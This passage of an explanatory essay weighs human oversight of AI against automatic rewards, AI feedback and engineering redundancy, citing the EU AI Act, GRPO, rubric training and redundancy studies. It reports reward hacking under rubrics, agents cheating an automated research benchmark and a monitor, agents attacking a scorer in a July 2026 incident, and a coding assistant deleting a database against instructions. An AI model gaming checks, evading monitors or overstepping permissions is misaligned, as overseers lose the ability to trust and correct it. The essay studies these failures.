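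These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

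In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context, which help cause the bias. An examiner who must review a hundred denials an hour will probably over-rely on the assistant, however well she understands the risk. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the research on automation bias.

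### Green's criticism of human oversight

A more basic criticism is that such rules depend on abilities people lack. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide any of these protections.

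An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve them after barely looking at them. The policies that demand meaningful oversight do not define it. When officials do have real discretion, they often reject an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Explaining an algorithm's recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

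Green traces the problem to the reason agencies adopt algorithms. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also thinks that ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and shifts the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that made the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a poor investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers. In such cases, the person held accountable had little power to prevent the mistake.

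Green does not want to leave the decisions to algorithms. He proposes that an agency should first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain approval through public, democratic review. If the proposal applied to the insurer, its executives would be answerable for deploying the assistant and would have to show that examiners catch its errors before citing the examiners as a safeguard.

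Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions, and it predates today's language models. An examiner can more easily check a denial that quotes a policy clause than a bare score. Green also cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he thinks better designs could help, such as asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But his criticism applies to Article 14 too, because he found that people lack several of the abilities the article lists, including interpreting the output and knowing when to override it.

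### What people would still have to do

Jain and colleagues concede that people's role may shrink to training and checking AI judges or writing rules for them. They also expect that, by default, AI alone will eventually outperform teams of people and AI consistently, in which case they see "little rationale" for keeping people in most decision-making loops. Their paper is therefore partly an appeal for research that would keep human judgement useful.

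On this account, people are still needed to write the standard and judge a sample, and perhaps to decide whether to deploy. The arguments do little to support having an examiner read every claim. Consulting policyholders occasionally could keep the standard up to date, and judging a sample could show whether the AI judge can still be trusted.

Al-Dahle argues that writing rules may not be enough. AI judges often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that can include only what its writer knew to measure. Suppose a rubric rewards denial letters that quote the policy, give the deadline for an appeal and avoid jargon. The assistant could earn full marks with a clear letter that quotes an irrelevant clause. Somebody has to read some of the letters to discover that the rubric needs another criterion.

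### The market for expert feedback

AI laboratories still buy a great deal of human expertise. Mercor, a San Francisco company and one of the largest suppliers, pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to help train and test AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

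Investors expect the business to keep growing. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation (CNA, 2026). Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody claims in the post announcing the investment, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He makes his money by selling that knowledge, so his forecast is weaker evidence than the customers' payments.

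Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude the human experts, who are contractors. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, put payments to contractors at more than $4 million a day and the full-time staff at around 400. At that rate, contractors would receive about $1.5 billion a year, and inference would cost as much only if the average employee earned about $1.2 million. Mercor probably still spends far more on human experts than on AI, though its staff may have grown since then.

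The laboratories' spending shows that they find human expertise worth buying at today's prices and with today's methods, but not that they will need it later. The revenue figure also combines human judgements with other products that Mercor sells. This year Mercor bought Deeptune, which has recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Some researchers think that such environments could replace human feedback for some kinds of work. If they are right, part of the money now goes towards reducing the need for raters. Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law.

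Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also expects large sales to AI start-ups and other big businesses, so the developers' share could fall even if they don't spend less. But there are so few large customers today that demand could drop quickly if two or three laboratories changed their methods.

### The supply of future experts

The experts who now judge AI outputs learned their professions partly by doing junior work. Al-Dahle worries that companies are automating this work first, so fewer people will acquire the judgement that evaluators need. A new claims examiner, for instance, might begin with claims for broken windows and burst pipes while a senior colleague checks her decisions. If an AI assistant takes over those claims, the insurer saves her salary and notices no loss as long as its senior examiners stay. When they retire, it may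 have nobody who can tell whether the assistant handles difficult claims correctly.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes this process with an economic model. Part of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning she cannot fully put it into words, and a novice acquires it by working beside her. The novice accepts a lower wage in return because this knowledge will raise her later earnings. Automation can break this exchange by letting the expert do more of the work without a novice. Output may rise at first, but less of the knowledge reaches the next generation.

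The evidence that this is already happening is weak. Al-Dahle reports that major technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019, but that period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of the fall. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that earlier technologies, such as cash machines, often left people other ways into an occupation, whereas companies now apply AI to the tasks beginners learn on. But it acknowledges that the labour-market findings it cites do not isolate junior software jobs.

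The loss would matter less if a few experts were enough. An insurer that needs people only to mark a sample of claims could train a small group using old cases and supervised practice. Raters in the Google DeepMind experiments became more accurate with practice, though checking sentences takes much less knowledge than deciding a disputed medical claim. The insurer would also have to pay for years of training before it saw any benefit, and a competitor could then hire away the people it had trained.

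Waiting to find out how many experts are needed is risky because they take so long to train. If an examiner needs ten years to become an expert, an insurer that stopped training examiners in 2026 and resumed in 2036 would have no new experts until 2046.

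## The view that automatic rewards and AI feedback can replace people

A developer who relies on experts has to wait for their verdicts, pay for them and handle their disagreements. To get more verifiable rewards or AI feedback, a developer mostly needs more computing power. Silver and Sutton also argue that training on human judgement limits a system to what people already recognise as good, even when the judgement is cheap and consistent.

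### The ceiling on human judgement

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They argue that people usually give feedback too early. An expert rates an AI health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so her rating is a prediction, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If the assistant finds better advice than she would give and she undervalues it, training makes the assistant less likely to give that advice. They conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a system can achieve.

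Supporters of this view use the history of physics as an example. A system trained 300 years ago to match expert answers might have reasoned using Newton's mechanics. Physicists moved beyond Newton by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results, which a system that only imitates experts cannot do.

Silver and Sutton would instead use what they call grounded rewards, which are based on measured consequences. A language tutor's reward could come from the student's exam results, and a fitness assistant's from the user's heart rate and sleep. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their proposal therefore still uses people's reports of what happened, though it no longer relies on experts to judge in advance.

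The best evidence for this view comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, found new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. A person spending one minute on each proof would need 800 years of full-time work to check them all.

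Most work has neither a winner, as games do, nor a checker, as formal proofs do. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from simulators to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They expect agents that act in the real world to find plenty of signals there, but this was still a prediction in 2025. Silver now has a commercial interest in that prediction. He is building Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory, to develop a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang and Lin, who are investors in the laboratory.

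### Training on verifiable rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek made training on verifiable rewards famous with its R1 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit their co-author Junxiao Song with proposing the learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
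2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group: score = (reward − average) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the claims assistant has to calculate the payment for a burst pipe, and two of its eight answers match the correct sum. The average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The size of these scores depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

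| Correct answers out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

A rare success gets a large score, so the model learns most from the occasional good answer to a hard problem. Using the group average also saves computing power. Earlier algorithms trained an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the average instead, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

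If all eight answers are wrong, the rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants of the algorithm. DAPO leaves out problems for which the model finds no correct answer, and Dr. GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation, because the division introduces a bias. Neither change helps with a problem that the model never solves. Someone has to supply an easier version or a worked example, or the developer has to start with a better model.

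DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and the required format, with no human examples at this stage. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's reasons. Examples were "time-intensive to gather", and a neural reward model might lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without doing the task better.

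R1-Zero reasoned well, and during training it began to reflect on its own steps and try alternatives. But its text was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For R1, DeepSeek added a small amount of human-designed data. In the last stage, it also used a preference model to reward helpfulness and safety, which the rule-based rewards did not cover, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). So even in this leading example of automatic rewards, DeepSeek used them for reasoning and relied on other signals for the rest.

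### AI feedback from written principles

Developers use AI feedback to try to automate the judgements that no program can make. The developer writes a list of principles, such as that a denial letter must not discourage the policyholder from appealing. The main model writes two letters about the same claim, and an AI judge picks the one that follows the principles better. The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these choices, and the rest of the training is the same as with human feedback.

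AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. At the prices Lambert estimates for 2026, people would charge at least about $1.4 million for that many comparisons, while an AI judge would cost less than $14,000. A developer who changes a principle can have the AI judge repeat all the comparisons, but would have to retrain human raters and pay them again.

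The approach became known through Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guiding training with the same fixed set of principles for every task. If the AI judge is accurate enough, people only have to write and revise the principles. But a principle such as "be accurate and helpful" gives a judge little help in choosing between two competent answers to a difficult medical question.

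### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

To give the judge more to go on, some developers write a rubric for every question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each criterion had a weight, and another AI model judged the answers. In the simplest version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

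reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. Training again uses GRPO, with 16 answers to each question, so one pass through the medical questions produces 320,000 answers. A doctor who spent three minutes on each answer would need 16,000 hours to mark them all.

A patient on a blood thinner might ask whether he can take ibuprofen. The rubric below is invented, but its weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls come from Gunjal and colleagues.

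| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises him to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions another painkiller | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Answer A scores higher than Answer B even though it contains a false statement. A doctor might well prefer B, but whoever set the weights favored A, perhaps without noticing.

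Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. They compared several ways of training a small model with such marks and tested the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| What the AI judge had to go on in training | HealthBench score |
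|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by an AI model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric by an AI model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did as well as the human ones, as long as the AI had a reference answer to work from. In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

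One weakness of these results is that, in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes during training would therefore have scored higher on the tests.

Rubrics can also improve training on problems whose answers a program can check. A program that checks only the final number rewards a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, whereas a rubric can penalise the faulty steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

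### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

Anthropic has gone further and had AI agents devise the training methods themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief;
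- compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- obedience to instructions hidden in the data a model processes (prompt injection);
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support;
- social bias;
- violations of privacy;
- reward hacking;
- concealment of uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result for the others and tried again. The score was the share of the safety gap, the distance to a perfect 100%, that the method closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for example, would close half the gap. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method that clearly damaged the model's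 general abilities was disqualified. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours and together contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI model charges, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though the computers for training would cost extra.

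Anthropic reports in its summary that, on deception, the automated methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. These figures exaggerate the agents' lead because they compare the agents' best method in each run with the average human idea. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method on deception performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

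Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt and improve the next. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the best score would still be about eight points too high. They also note that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

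In another test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well. The agents without a human idea could still draw on human work because they all read the published research first. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a single published technique.

An early test on a large commercial model supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten failures.

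The study is good evidence that, once a benchmark exists, automated trial and error can replace much of the human work of finding a method. Chen and colleagues first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

### Who writes the checks

In all of these methods, people decided in advance what would count as success. They wrote the tests or supplied the correct answers for verifiable rewards, and they wrote the principles for AI feedback. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and they propose that people keep choosing or building benchmarks while agents search for methods. An agent can do nothing about a new or rare failure if nobody has built a benchmark for it.

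Defenders of automation can reply that this is a small and shrinking job. A list of principles is short. Writing rubrics for every question is a much larger task, with 140,000 to 400,000 criteria for 20,000 questions, but an AI model can do it. The HealthBench results partly support this reply. For the AI-written rubrics, reference answers added about four points. Gunjal and colleagues used these answers as a substitute for expert guidance. A better model might not need them, but their experiment cannot show that.

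Market data do not yet suggest that laboratories need less expert work. According to the summary by 茄子, Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and about two-thirds of it goes to the human experts. However, some of those experts may be writing tests and rubrics rather than rating answers.

### Reward hacking

A typical failure of automatic rewards is that a system can satisfy the check without serving the check's purpose. Suppose the insurer rewards its assistant for every denial that no policyholder appeals. The assistant could earn this grounded reward by denying fewer valid claims, or by writing letters that make an appeal seem hopeless. Training reinforces whichever behaviour raises the reward faster.

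How models game a reward depends on how their answers are checked. They mostly exploit explicit rules when the rewards are verifiable. When graded against rubrics, they flatter the user, praise their own answers or write at great length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress under rubrics is real. They work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, and three of them had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a model on medical and science questions using rewards from one AI judge, and had a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

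With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel considered most of the new credit undeserved. The judge often accepted answers that met only some parts of a criterion, or gave credit for points that the answers never stated. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Better judges therefore reduce this kind of reward hacking considerably, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that they do not eliminate it.

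The rubrics caused another problem that a better judge could not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

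The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations. The panel is also made up of AI models. On single criteria, they agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but nobody tested whether doctors would share the panel's overall preference for the untrained model.

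Automatic methods can detect some of this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to mark the answers every 20 training steps, and treats a growing gap between its marks and the training judge's as a sign of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning signal that needs no second judge. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric, and it closely followed the panel's marks in all four main training runs. But because the signal uses the same rubric, it cannot reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* also marks by the rubric, and the paper acknowledges that its marks are not ground truth.

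Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the detected cheats became a reported result. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that another model would have caught. Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

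In a more serious incident in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI first said, as The Decoder reported, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they had no honest way to pass. The incident shows that capable agents may target the scorer itself, which makes a check less trustworthy when they are most determined to pass it. Because it happened during a test, it does not show what automatic rewards would have taught the agents in training.

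Silver and Sutton anticipate the general problem. They suggest that users report how satisfied they are and that the system adjust its mix of grounded rewards in response, so that a small amount of human feedback corrects a large amount of automatic learning. They compare this with the way people revise goals when they see others gaming those goals, and admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

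The correction also comes only after users have noticed a problem. This is acceptable for a recipe, but a dosing system that learned from its patients' reactions would have to harm some of them first. If only one error in a million is tolerable, the system would need to learn from a simulator or past records instead, and someone would have to check that these resemble real patients.

### Which human judgements the view makes unnecessary

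The view is right that a person need not judge every output from which a model learns. R1-Zero learned to reason from a program's checks of its answers, and the automated researchers improved models without anyone rating their answers. These results concern training and do not settle whether a person must approve the decisions a model makes once it is in use.

Whether people must judge a sample depends on the task. An insurer can have a program check every payment against a schedule of benefits, so examiners need to look only for cases the schedule doesn't fit. For open-ended medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the fault in the rubrics only by having AI models judge the answers without the rubrics. This result shows a need for independent judgement, but not that the judgement must be human.

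This view is largely compatible with its opponents' claim that people need to set the standard. Silver and Sutton let the user's goals and satisfaction determine which signals the system pursues, and the developers of the other methods began with human principles, reference answers or benchmarks. AI models can already draft much of the detail of a standard, but in these studies they worked towards aims that people had set.

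None of the experiments tested whether a person must make the final decision to deploy. Silver and Sutton point out that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and so require "a high bar of trust". A developer who removes people from training may therefore need stronger evidence before releasing the system.

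## The view that high reliability comes from engineering, not from more judgement

An airliner is far more reliable than its inspectors and most of its parts, because its designers make sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the engineering view would build AI systems the same way. The claims assistant would still make mistakes, but other parts of the insurer's system would keep most of them from doing harm.

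### Reliable systems from fallible parts

Computers already depend on this approach. Memory chips and communication lines constantly lose and flip bits. Engineers add extra bits that let the machine detect and repair these errors, so programmers can treat the hardware as if it were error-free. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that systems built on language models need error correction too.

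Human checking adds much less reliability than engineering does. If each human check adds about one nine, as the Health and Safety Executive's figures suggest, a manufacturer who wanted seven nines would need seven successive checkers whose mistakes were independent. More training feedback also has a limit, because the model learns the mistakes that most raters share.

Measurements of AI agents give the view some support. In Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to a US government agency, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues report testing 14 models, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. By reliability they mean consistent behaviour, tolerance of small changes and an agent's ability to predict its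 own failures. They wrote in March 2026 that agents working alone where a failure could be catastrophic would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no agent came close.

The same study also suggests that training can help. The models did get better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate and at avoiding harmful violations, apparently because developers had trained them to do so. The researchers want developers to train for consistency too.

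### Redundancy and shared errors

Redundancy means giving several parts the same job, so that one can make up for another's failure. Suppose three checkers read every decision the claims assistant makes. Each misses 10% of the wrong ones, and the insurer stops a decision if any checker objects. If the checkers err independently, the chance that all three miss a wrong decision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

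If all three checkers instead share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because they misread the same clause, they will all miss the same 1% of wrong decisions. Each checker misses another 9% independently, so together they miss about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1.1%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

| Checkers | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
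|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If checkers err on any of the same cases, their combined error rate soon stops falling as more are added. An insurer with three similar checkers should look for one that works differently, such as a program that recalculates the payment, before paying for a fourth of the same kind. The gain from adding AI judges depends on how often different models err on the same cases, which researchers can measure.

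More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions, 14% of correct decisions will draw at least one objection. The insurer could stop a decision only when at least two checkers object. That would cut false alarms to 0.7%, but even if the checkers' errors were independent, they would let through 2.8% of wrong decisions instead of 0.1%.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

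Redundancy works well against wear, because two valves seldom wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not automatically hold for software, whose faults lie in the design. Two copies of a program contain the same mistake and fail on the same input. In N-version programming, several teams try to avoid this by writing their own programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output.

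*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each version went through a million automated tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). But two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have by chance. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

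A likely reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working independently still made errors on the same ones. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The result is still consistent with a smaller benefit from voting, which removes any error that only one version makes.

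Engineers can hardly test whether software versions fail independently at the low failure rates they need. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs, and confirming that would take tens of billions of runs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates.

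Cost used to discourage N-version programming, because five programs cost about five times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started experimenting with them again. An insurer could have one model write ten programs to calculate benefits, then compare their results. But if the policy contains an ambiguous sentence, the model may well misread it the same way in all ten programs, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

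### A million steps without an error

Meyerson's group, most of whom work at Cognizant, used redundancy within a single long task. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves. The group's system, MAKER, made every move of the 20-disk puzzle correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

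For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It gives the model the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and asks only for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because the model had often become confused before writing such an answer.
3. It asks again until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then goes on to the next move.

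Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p and competes with one wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The probability of completing the puzzle is this figure multiplied by itself once for each of the 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Success if single answers err 1 time in 100 | Success if single answers err 1 time in 1,000 |
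|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The model erred on the order of once in 1,000 short answers, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks remain affordable. Asking for several moves at a time would have been more expensive, because the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

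The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to plan. A short list of disks describes the whole position, and each move has one correct answer, so a program can count votes by checking for exact matches. The model's errors were also close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong in both. Even so, one of the million moves took 18 rounds of voting.

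Voting makes a systematic error more likely. If the claims assistant misreads an exclusion clause 60% of the time, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three is right only 23% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to know whether models can follow instructions over a very long task, and they leave open which important tasks can be divided so finely. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had models break the task into steps, with promising results. For the insurer, checking that an accident happened while the policy was in force might be a suitable step. Deciding whether an operation was medically necessary is harder to break into steps, and examiners may disagree about the answer.

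### Limits and undo

Engineers can also restrict what a component is able to do. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a database against its instructions. It could not have done so if it had lacked permission to delete anything.

The insurer could have an ordinary program reject any payment above the policy limit and hold every other payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. If the limit halves the average harm of an uncorrected error and the delay halves the share of errors that nobody corrects, the tolerable error rate rises fourfold, even though the assistant is no more accurate. Princeton CITP considers ways to undo an action especially important when no person reviews it first.

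Dividing the work into small steps makes such limits easier to set, because each step needs little information and few permissions. But somebody has to foresee a harm to set a limit that prevents it. A cap on payments doesn't help a patient whose valid claim the assistant denies. Some actions, such as injecting a drug, also can't be undone.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof can cover every case, including those that nobody tests. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the argument in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before.

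A computer check of a proof can succeed where expert review fails. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees of a leading journal could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

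In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for similar guarantees for AI systems that could do great harm. Their approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure.

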